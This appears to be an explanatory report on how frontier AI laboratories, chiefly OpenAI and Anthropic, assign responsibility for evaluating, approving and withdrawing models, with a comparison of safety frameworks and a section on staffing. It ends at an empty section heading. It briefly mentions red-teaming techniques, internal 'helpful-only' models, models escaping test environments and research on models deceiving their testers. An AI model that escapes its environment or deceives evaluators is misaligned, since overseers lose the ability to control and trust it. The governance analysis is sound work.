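# Who is responsible for releasing frontier AI models: staffing, accountability and turnover at AI laboratories

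## The decisions and jobs between training and release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and are known in the field as laboratories. A newly trained model can write text and computer code and operate other software, but the laboratory's staff do not yet know everything it can do. Someone has to find out, choose protections, and decide who may use the model and for what. This last choice is the release decision, and it covers both internal deployment (use inside the company that built the model) and external deployment (access for customers, selected partners or the public).

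The outline of the process is only a few years old. *Frontier AI regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) proposed that developers assess a model's risks before deployment, let outsiders scrutinise it, base deployment decisions on the results, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares these steps with older standards like those medical device makers follow. Under those standards, a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, then measures the risk. If the risk is above that limit, the company adds protections and measures again, and it releases the product only when the risk is within the limit.

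### From capability tests to withdrawal

The work begins with capability tests, or evaluations. Evaluators, who include engineers and specialists in fields such as biology or computer security, set the model tasks to find out whether it could help someone do things like attack a network or make a weapon. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes two common methods. Evaluators give the model harmful requests and check whether it refuses. They also try to get round its safeguards with role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questioning, a practice known as red-teaming. Tests with a single question can miss a model that refuses at first but gives way as the user gradually changes the context. Besides test scores, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists outside research, expert consultation and experience with models already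 in use as evidence. The seemingly technical choices at this stage about what to test, how hard to try and when to stop limit what everybody later in the process can know. If evaluators don't try hard enough to draw out an ability, they will report a low score that falsely reassures people.

Risk analysts and policy staff then compare the results with the capability thresholds in the laboratory's published safety framework. A threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies apply thresholds differently. For some, reaching a threshold means "do not release" or "stop development", with little detail on protections. Others set a series of levels, each with specific safety and security standards. Companies also often leave out a safety margin, although the European Union's code of practice for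 general-purpose AI calls for one to allow for weak tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that users disable. Laboratories set their own limits, whereas in American aviation the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Applying these limits still takes considerable judgement. For example, a model may fall just below the threshold for several risks at once, and frameworks often have no explicit rule for adding them up.

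If the risk is too high, the company next decides which safeguards to use. Engineers in the tradition that Ziosi and colleagues describe prefer protections built into the product, because guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. For a model, the nearest equivalent is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Filtering seems to work better for complex scientific knowledge than for simpler tendencies such as toxic language, and it is too late to do it once the model has been trained. Safeguards engineers therefore also train the model to refuse certain requests and build filters around it. Security staff protect the model from theft, policy staff write the rules on permitted use, and lawyers check the company's legal duties. Evaluators should then repeat their tests with the safeguards switched on.

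Some developers assemble the results into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers developed the method for mature technologies whose hazards they understood fairly well. A safety case cannot rule out a hazard that nobody has thought of, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that it may create a false sense of safety.

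The laboratory lets its own staff use the model, often before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats this as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Somebody must decide which staff get access, for which tasks, and whether the model may access the internet, the company's code and its computing clusters. These decisions ought to rest on the same test results and safeguard checks, which evaluators, security staff and the managers of the research teams that want the model are best placed to supply.

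External release can also be gradual or limited. A laboratory may start with a few vetted partners and widen access as it learns from them, or keep the model on its own servers so that customers can use it without holding a copy. Product managers plan the features, customers and dates, while lawyers settle the terms. A senior executive typically approves the launch based on the test results, the safeguards report and early users' findings. The approval also sets who can use the model and under what conditions.

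Work continues after the launch because users attach new tools to a model and discover prompts that the evaluators never tried. Tests before release may therefore underestimate what the model can do, as Neilon (2024) points out in *From Crisis to Control*. Neilon describes a plan from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, under which a company prepares, monitors, acts and recovers. To prepare, staff agree on triggers, such as unusual patterns of use or outside reports of misuse, and write down who will do what when one occurs. Analysts then watch for the triggers and sort incidents by urgency. Enforcement staff can close an account and engineers can restrict a feature, but taking the whole model away from paying customers reverses the release decision, so it needs someone with the same authority. A company can no longer withdraw a model once it has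 published the weights, the numbers that make up the model, because it cannot call back the copies.

### Doing the work, advising, deciding and answering for it

A person can have one or more of four roles in any of these steps. The evaluator who runs a test is responsible for doing it properly. A reviewer who reads the results and recommends against release has an advisory role, and may be overruled even if she is right. The decision-maker has the authority to say yes or no. The accountable person must explain the decision afterwards and face the consequences if the explanation is poor. In small organisations, one person often has all four roles. A laboratory with separate teams for evaluation, safeguards, product and law cannot work this way, so it has to specify who holds each role.

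*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines a decision owner as an identifiable person, not a committee or a job title, who has the authority to decide and whom others can later ask to explain the decision. The paper proposes that the company record, before it acts, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The company adds the outcome later. In the paper's terms, a record alone provides only answerability, while accountability also requires that the explanation can lead to a consequence, such as a correction, a change in the institution or a sanction. The paper also argues that one person should not be blamed for the failure of a whole company, and that the record should provide a defence for a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Its support comes mostly from a comparison with fifty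 older mechanisms, such as the poll before a rocket launch, in which a "no-go" from any station holds the rocket. This is good evidence that other fields have found ways to give somebody a clear power to refuse, but it is harder to say how much naming a decision owner would improve a laboratory's judgement.

A narrower idea is the risk owner, the person answerable for keeping one named risk within accepted limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether every key risk they track has one. The bar is not very high, since a framework under which staff make a recommendation and executive officers "or their delegates" take the final decision scored 75 per cent on that criterion. Such a rule separates advice from decision, but an outsider, or perhaps even an employee, would not know from it whom to ask.

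In a fictional example, a laboratory has a new model and a launch date. The evaluator tests whether the model can break into computer networks and finds it just under the threshold. She mentions partway through her report that she tested an earlier version, without the web browser that the product team was still building. The safeguards engineer reads the summary, builds a filter for the kinds of request it lists, and shows that the filter blocks nearly all of them in ordinary chat. The product manager adds the browser because the first customers want it, and checks that testing and safeguards each have a signature. A vice-president chairs the launch meeting, finds no objection in the papers and approves the release. Three weeks later, a customer uses the model, through the browser, to break into another firm's systems.

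When the company asks what went wrong, all four can truthfully defend what they did. The evaluator disclosed the gap in her tests, the engineer built what the summary called for, the product manager had the signatures she needed, and the vice-president followed the advice he was given. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the evidence covered the product customers received. Responsibility is unclear again on the night of the break-in. An engineer on call can see the misuse but does not know whether she may switch off the browser for everyone, and the vice-president, as far as anyone can tell, has the authority to launch products but not to withdraw them.

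A decision owner would have had to put her name to the claim that the tests matched the product, which would have given her a strong reason to read the whole report. She might still have approved the launch. Naming an owner does not supply a missing test, and an owner who joins only at the launch meeting inherits choices that others made weeks before. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that the record has to include the earlier ones that made it inevitable. In the fictional case, the important earlier decision was to test without the browser.

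### Why internal deployment needs an owner too

A model with access to the internet can affect other people's systems from inside the laboratory, before outsiders can use it. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares this to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not on board. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that a company may keep a model in-house for its entire life, and that internal uses range from helping with small tasks in the legal or personnel department to running large parts of the company's research with little supervision.

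Safeguards may be weaker on models used inside a laboratory than on those released to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers commonly work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Safeguards often reduce capability, which gives staff in a hurry a motive to remove them, and the company risks less damage to its reputation than it would with customers. An internal model might also have access to the code, computing power and oversight tools that the laboratory will use for its successor. The paper presents much of this as plausible rather than established, because Stix and colleagues found no public evidence on what access internal models have. Internal access can also spread from team to team without anyone having to approve it, whereas an external release involves a date,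 a contract and an announcement, all of which require someone's approval.

The decision whether to release a model may become more important. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view on whether laboratories would release models capable of doing AI research. Ten expected laboratories to keep such models internal, and only four expected public deployment. These are guesses from a small but fairly well-informed group.

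Outsiders generally cannot tell who approves a model for internal use, which tests come first, whether access widens in stages, or who could withdraw it. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), model reports do not provide this information because they cover individual models at public release, and what companies disclose about their internal use of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) is voluntary and sporadic. In a survey of AI companies' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation, asked whether internal deployment was subject to the same risk management as external deployment, a formal but less stringent version, or no formal requirements.

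The law on internal deployment is not yet settled. Pistillo finds arguments on both sides on whether the European Union's AI Act applies to it, and the answer depends in large part on the Act's exemption for scientific research and development. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. Transformer reports that neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards, and that in California developers file their regular risk reports privately with a state office. An earlier draft of the California bill would have made those reports public, but companies opposed it.

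Stix and colleagues propose separating the people who do the work from those who decide. An internal team would run the tests, control access and write a report, and a board, preferably of outside experts, would decide which staff, if any, could use the model and for what purpose. By the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, however, the board would not own the decision unless one identifiable person answered for what it approved.

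That person would also need evidence she can trust, which is becoming harder to obtain. Pistillo and colleagues report that humans still make the important go/no-go decisions at the laboratories, but review less than 0.01 per cent of what internal AI agents do. Agents now also help to build safety tests and summarise the results, so an executive may approve a model based on findings that other models produced and filtered. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies list the decisions that only humans may make, then test the human approvers by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones they reject.

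## Who decides under the laboratories' own rules

The safety frameworks that laboratories publish are the best public evidence of who is supposed to approve a model. OpenAI and Anthropic each describe who assesses the risks, who gives advice, who decides, and who is told afterwards. The two companies differ mainly in who can stop the chief executive. At OpenAI, an internal group advises the chief executive, and the board can reverse his decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive makes the decision with a second officer, and the two need approval from the board and a separate trust only in one special case.

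### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers very large-scale harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model needs adequate safeguards before deployment if it reaches "High", and during development if it reaches "Critical". In the second case, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

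The rules apply to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. They also apply to an AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it, and to a significant change in how people can use an existing model, if the earlier reports no longer fit. This last rule would probably have covered the browser in the fictional case above. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a body of leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the framework applies. But somebody must first notice that a case is doubtful, and OpenAI does not give that job to anyone in particular.

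Once a model is in the process, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a slower investigation, such as red-teaming by experts or a laboratory study. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the protection against each, how well the protection works, and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose different conditions. OpenAI asks the group to keep further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is a reasonable request to make of advisers, but it tilts their instructions slightly towards release.

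The group only advises. "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person he designates, accepts whatever risk remains and decides whether to release the model. Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, because OpenAI does not want the group to be able to "filibuster". This is reasonable, since an advisory group should not be able to block a decision by failing to meet, and urgent restrictions on a model should not have to wait for a meeting. Read literally, though, the rule also allows Leadership to release a model on which the group has made no recommendation.

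Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which Leadership may renew. The chair makes any final decisions for the group, and OpenAI expects the post to rotate but sets no fixed term. Rotation brings in people who have not already defended last year's judgements, but a new chair may face a hard case before she has seen many easy ones. A member who wants to be reappointed depends on the executive whose releases she reviews. Because the chair makes the final decisions, the group's recommendation to the chief executive may be one person's view, and OpenAI does not require the chair to pass on members' objections.

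OpenAI documents the reports sent to the SAG and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. OpenAI also commits to publishing its reasons for going ahead with major deployments. It does not commit to telling the public or its own staff when Leadership has rejected the group's advice.

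Changes to the framework follow the same process, in which the SAG makes a recommendation and Leadership decides. The chief executive can therefore change the thresholds that restrict his own releases, unless the board intervenes.

The framework covers internal deployment only in part. A model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. For a model with High ability in AI research, the only corresponding safeguard listed is stronger security, although this ability is likely to matter most in internal use.

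### The board committee above him

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. The first members OpenAI (2024) listed were Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman therefore helped oversee decisions that he was responsible for making. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. In September, the SSC became an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024).

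Under the *Preparedness Framework* the committee has "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can demand reports from Leadership, but the power to reverse a decision belongs to the full board. OpenAI has said elsewhere that the SSC can delay a release, but the framework does not explain how. It does not require anyone to tell the committee about a release beforehand, or to alert it when Leadership goes against the SAG's advice. If the chief executive approved a launch against that advice, the committee could review the decision and the board could reverse it, but perhaps only after customers had started to use the model. A late reversal would still be much better than none if the model ran on OpenAI's own servers, but it would achieve little if OpenAI had published the weights.

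It has also become less obvious which board this is, because OpenAI wrote the framework in April 2025 and reorganised itself that October. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and each has a board. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board. Kolter sits only on that board, as Fortune (2025) reported, but an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general gives him "full observation rights" at meetings of the company's board. Kolter said his committee would keep its existing powers. The framework refers only to "the Board", and the most natural reading today is that the Foundation's directors can reverse a release.

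In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021, later founded the Alignment Research Center, and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join the boards of both the company and the non-profit. According to the Foundation's announcement, however, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

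Christiano can judge the technical evidence for himself and takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously, but his appointment does not change the committee's powers. He also keeps his government post, where he will stay out of everything that concerns OpenAI and out of all model evaluations. This deals with the obvious conflict of interest, but the government loses his help with the work he had been doing there. Fortune counted four members of the SSC in November 2025, so there would now be five if nobody has left.

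### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI still calls the older framework the foundation of its approach, and the new document refers to the older one for the details of who approves a deployment. The chain from the SAG to Leadership to the board therefore did not change.

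Most of what the second framework adds concerns legal entities. OpenAI makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for following the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for following the European code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for European purposes, but OpenAI does not state whether they could keep a model out of Europe after the chief executive had approved it. Naming an entity helps a regulator know whom to contact or fine. It is less useful to somebody who wants to know why OpenAI accepted a particular risk, because an entity is not a decision owner in Rosenbacke and colleagues' sense.

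The new document also sets a much lower threshold for the harm it covers, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, so a danger could count under only one of the two frameworks. When the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. This record could be quite valuable later, because if one of those conditions occurs, the company has already agreed that its earlier reasoning no longer holds. When the risk is too high, OpenAI writes that "the model is not deployed" without further protections, but does not say who would refuse to deploy it.

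The document names several senior posts, including the Head of Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel, and gives them the role of proposing updates to it. The legal department runs that process. Material changes go to the SSC and the Irish directors "for oversight", and a list of changes is made public within 30 days. The Head of Preparedness leads OpenAI's work on severe risks, but neither framework gives her an individual say in whether a model is released. She may well have one in practice, for instance as a member of the SAG, but an outsider could not tell this from the rules.

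### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic has revised its rules more often, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fifth version in under five months. The policy's central document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all public models and the internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than before. Internal specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide together whether the assessment is good enough and what to do about any development or deployment plans that depend on it.

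The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, checks that major contracts fit the policy, and makes sure the work has enough resources. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it where it is unclear, and receives reports of violations. The same person could therefore read an ambiguous rule generously, approve a release on that reading, and then receive the complaint about it.

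Anthropic has some protection against this. Employees can take a complaint to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer's conduct must be able to reach a board member. The board gets an update on complaints every quarter. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

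The policy requires both the chief executive and the RSO to approve a release, which implies that a model cannot be approved if the RSO refuses. But the policy does not call this a veto, and it has no procedure for resolving a disagreement. It also does not say who appoints the officer, who can dismiss them, or whom they report to. If the chief executive can replace the officer at will, a refusal may only delay the release until a successor approves it. The policy does not name the officer, nor does it bar them from holding a second job, such as running the research that produces the models.

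The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust rank above these two. The Trust is a body of trustees, separate from the company's investors, that helps choose the board. Both bodies hear of an ordinary decision after the chief executive and the RSO have approved the report. They have to give their own approval only when the case for going ahead gives a major role to "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same risk. The argument may sometimes be correct, but any company in a race will find it attractive, and every competitor can use it at the same time, so it makes sense to send it to people further from the race. The weakness is that the two executives who would otherwise decide alone will presumably be the first to judge whether the argument plays a major role or only a supporting one.

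OpenAI allows a similar argument. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it confirms the facts, says publicly that it is doing so, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter in substance than Anthropic's, but OpenAI does not require the board's approval, so the decision would go to the chief executive as usual.

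### What version 3 kept and changed

Version 3.0, of February 2026, was a complete rewrite, but the chief executive and the RSO still make the decision together, as they did under version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025. The board and the trust now learn of the decision later. Under version 2.2, the two executives shared it with them "before moving forward", in Anthropic's words. Now they share it promptly after approving the report. The difference may be only a few days, but a director could have used those days to ask them to wait.

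In return, the board and the trust gained the power to approve or refuse a report that depends heavily on marginal risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, lists this among the February version's commitments. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 expanded the trust's powers in April. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and it is entitled to regular briefings.

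The reviewers work under fairly strong rules. They may have no financial interest in Anthropic, they see almost everything the company removes from the public version, and Anthropic asks them to publish their disagreements. However, Anthropic must commission a review only if a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out information an outside researcher would need. The trust can ask for one in other cases. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and have 30 days to comment, so their views will normally arrive after the chief executive and the RSO have decided, and will mostly influence the next decision. Anthropic hopes that reviews will eventually be finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

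The rewrite also made reports less closely tied to individual releases. Under version 2.2, a notably more capable model had its own assessment, and the two executives made a decision about that model. A Risk Report now covers many models and does not come out with each launch. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. For a riskier internal model, it has 30 days from recognising the risk to publish the analysis, and the next Risk Report reviews how it made the decision. The RSO's general duty to approve deployments presumably covers these cases, but the full procedure, with its internal critics and notice to the board, applies to the Risk Report.

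The largest change is that Anthropic no longer has to restrict deployment and further scaling whenever it cannot show that it has the required safeguards, as it did under version 2.2. In version 3 it promises delay mainly in two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research. Either Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors, or it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained the risk, in which case it must match them. It may still pause at other times and says it would strongly consider doing so. Anthropic's reason for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones may set the pace. The new rule leaves more to the judgement of two people, who must now decide how far ahead Anthropic is as well as how dangerous the model is. The policy does not specify who determines that Anthropic has a lead.

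Anthropic's executives have less freedom than OpenAI's to change their company's policy. The chief executive and the RSO can propose changes, but the board must approve them after consulting the trust. The table compares the two companies' decision chains.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Staff, in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | Internal specialists, in a Risk Report every three to six months |
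| Who advises | The SAG | Internal critics and, usually, trusted outsiders |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a person he designates | The chief executive and the RSO together |
| Who can overrule | The board may reverse a decision | The board and the trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role; no stated power in other cases |
| Who is told | The SSC has "visibility" and can demand reports; staff can request a summary | The board and the trust, promptly after approval; at least 200 employees see the full report |
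| Who changes the rules | The chief executive or his designee, on the SAG's advice | The board, after consulting the trust |
| Left unsaid | Who the designee is; when the SSC must hear of a release; whether dissent within the SAG reaches the top | Who appoints and can remove the RSO; what happens if the two disagree; who finds that Anthropic has a lead |

### How the published frameworks score

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI also have frameworks. The widest comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which SaferAI produced in December 2025. It scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, which SaferAI took largely from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. For each of the 780 scores, the study gives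 the relevant quotation, the reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so readers can dispute individual scores.

The scores were low, with a median of 18 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8. The study calculates that a company would score 54 per cent if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Of the four groups, governance had the largest gap between the median, 20 per cent, and the score for the best practices combined, 75 per cent. Governance is probably also the easiest to improve quickly. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from frontier models, but laboratories could appoint risk officers and set up audit committees, as companies in other industries did decades ago.

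One criterion is whether the company has a dedicated executive risk officer. The median score was zero. Anthropic got 75 per cent for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each got 25 per cent for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, a function that checks the company's controls and reports to the board. SaferAI often found it unclear from the frameworks who had the final decision or a veto, and most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

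OpenAI scores zero here because it lacks a separate officer whose main job is risk, although it names a final decision-maker more plainly than many companies do. SaferAI assumes that a good framework resembles that of a well-run bank or nuclear operator. That is a sensible starting point, but someone who thinks the people who build the models should make safety decisions would choose different criteria and might rank the companies differently. By the study's own account, its scoring also involves subjective judgement and records whether a commitment is present, whatever its quality. A committee with no real power could therefore earn credit because the framework mentions it.

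The scores are also out of date for at least one company. In December 2025 Anthropic was still on version 2.2 of its policy, and OpenAI had not yet published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic would probably keep its score for its risk officer, since the post and its main powers remain, and the trust's new role might raise its oversight score a little. The rewritten policy could well score lower on other criteria, because SaferAI warns that companies which measure their risk against competitors may all lower their standards together. OpenAI's score would probably rise little for its new list of officers, who can propose changes to a document but have no stated power over releases.

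### From the rule to the practice

A published rule is useful even if it is incomplete. Employees can see whose approval a release needs and object when it is missing. Outsiders can compare the rule with later events and see when the company weakens it, at least if the company keeps old versions and explains the changes. Anthropic does this fairly well, with a dated history going back to 2023. The rule may also have some legal force. SaferAI notes that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This makes vague wording safer for the company, because a promise to "consider" something is hard to violate.

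Companies can still depart from their own rules, and usually only they are in a position to know. In October 2024 Anthropic chose to publish a review of its first year under the policy, disclosing several lapses that outsiders would not otherwise have known about. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one domain the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which seems plausible for the three-day delay but is harder to assess for tests that may have understated what a model could do. It then doubled the interval between evaluations to six months, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed work. This may have been the right decision, but it also meant that the company relaxed a deadline it had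 missed.

Following a rule can also require more judgement than its wording suggests. In February 2026 the people identified in Anthropic's framework had to determine whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic concluded that the model had not, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

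The most informative facts about practice would be figures such as how often the SAG has advised against a release, how often Leadership went ahead anyway, and how long the decision-makers had to read the reports. Neither company's framework requires it to publish these figures. They would also need careful interpretation. If OpenAI's chief executive had accepted every SAG recommendation, this might mean that he takes its advice very seriously, or that its members have learned to recommend only what he is likely to accept.

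## Why few people have done this work, and what other professions offer

A laboratory that wants someone to lead its work on severe risks has far fewer candidates than a company hiring a finance director, which can interview people who have done the job for twenty years. Many of the laboratory's candidates also work for its competitors.

The jobs are new and rare. OpenAI set up its preparedness team in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy the same year, so hardly anyone has spent much more than three years judging models against written danger thresholds. Of the twelve companies SaferAI scored, only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. Many more people have run evaluations or built filters, but few of them have had to tell a chief executive to delay a launch.

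Much of the work is confidential, partly for good reasons. A detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon might help someone build one, and a report on a weak safeguard shows attackers where to try. Laboratories also keep their internal arguments about releases private. Outsiders therefore cannot learn the job by reading about it, and employers cannot easily find out whether a candidate was good at it. Even the candidate's former colleagues may not know, because when no disaster follows a release, the person who recommended it may have judged well or been lucky. Such disasters are rare, so a three-year record is too short to tell which.

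Staff may also be unsure what they can discuss with outside experts. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its policies on sensitive information. Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety bodies, that they followed the working norms of the time, under which OpenAI encouraged them to draw on independent safety organisations. The dispute is hard to judge from outside. But if researchers this experienced could misread the rules, others will probably say less to outsiders, and fewer people outside the company will learn the work.

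The combination of skills is the hardest thing to recruit for. The person in charge needs to know enough machine learning to tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a weak test. She needs to understand threats, for instance which step in making a pathogen most amateurs fail at, because a model that helps only with the easy steps adds little danger. She needs to know enough computer security to judge whether someone could steal the model, or whether the model could get out of its test environment. She needs product judgement to predict how customers will actually use the model and how much a safeguard will hinder the honest ones. She also needs enough standing to disagree with executives and be listened to.

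Few careers teach more than two of these. A laboratory can hire specialists and put a generalist in charge of them, as most large organisations do. But the generalist must still notice when two sound reports don't fit together, which nobody did in the fictional browser case.

### The job OpenAI advertised

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness to lead and carry out the technical strategy behind its *Preparedness Framework*. The duties included building capability evaluations, working out how people might misuse a model, and overseeing safeguards against cyber and biological risks. The new head would also interpret test results, make sure they informed launch decisions, and revise the framework as new risks appeared.

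OpenAI wanted deep technical expertise in machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a related field of risk. The "or" suggests that OpenAI did not expect to find all of these in one person. It also looked for experience of leading technical teams, designing rigorous tests for complex systems, and making high-stakes judgements under uncertainty. No licence or professional qualification exists for the work, so OpenAI could not ask for one.

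Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* that the job paid $555,000 a year plus equity. Altman warned that it would be stressful and that the new head would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". In the same post he asked for help with giving defenders strong cyber tools while keeping them from attackers, with the release of biological capabilities, and with gaining confidence in the safety of systems that can improve themselves. Rogelberg adds users' mental health to the list. The cyber and biological problems have established specialists, but nobody has long experience of running self-improving AI systems safely, so OpenAI could not hire someone with that experience at any salary.

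OpenAI's leadership kept the power to make launch decisions, which leaves the Head of Preparedness in an awkward position. People outside the company will tend to see her as the person who stops dangerous models from being released, but under the rules she is answerable mainly for the quality of the evidence.

### Where the job holders came from

OpenAI's first Head of Preparedness, Aleksander Madry, was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had studied how small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a machine-learning system. OpenAI later moved him to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who also led preparedness, had run applied machine learning and then responsible AI at Facebook. Dylan Scandinaro, who took the job in 2026, had done product and technical work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic's first two Responsible Scaling Officers, Sam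 McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were co-founders who had trained as physicists.

All five knew machine learning or the companies that build it, which matters because a leader who cannot follow the evidence has to take other people's word for it. As far as their public careers show, none had come up through a profession in which a regulator examines people before they may make safety decisions. The two physicists' standing as founders might help them more than any title in a disagreement with the rest of the management, though founders also have a large personal stake in the company's success. Scandinaro's time in product work should help him see how a safeguard will affect a launch.

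The specialists below this level come from an equally small field. Tomek Korbak wrote his doctorate on training language models to behave as intended, worked at Anthropic, and then joined OpenAI. Jasmine Wang was an intern at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and returned to OpenAI in 2025 to help run its work on safety cases. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people testing them. According to Korbak and colleagues, the three had started a paper together before any of them joined OpenAI for this work. Their careers show that people can enter the field through a few laboratories, institutes and non-profit groups, but few have done so.

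A company in a hurry will therefore hire from a rival. Somebody like Scandinaro has seen how another laboratory handles a powerful model before its release, and can start work without a year of training. He will also notice if his new employer gives evaluators three days for a test that took three weeks at his last one, whereas an employee who has worked at only one company may assume its practices are the only possible ones.

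Scandinaro can bring his judgement to OpenAI, but not Anthropic's confidential tests or records. He also has to learn OpenAI's models and find out which colleagues will tell him bad news early. His move left the industry with the same number of people able to do the work. When laboratories hire from one another, they also spread shared assumptions. If every laboratory thinks a certain kind of test is good enough, someone who moves between them is unlikely to question it.

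### Robinson's case for looking outside the field

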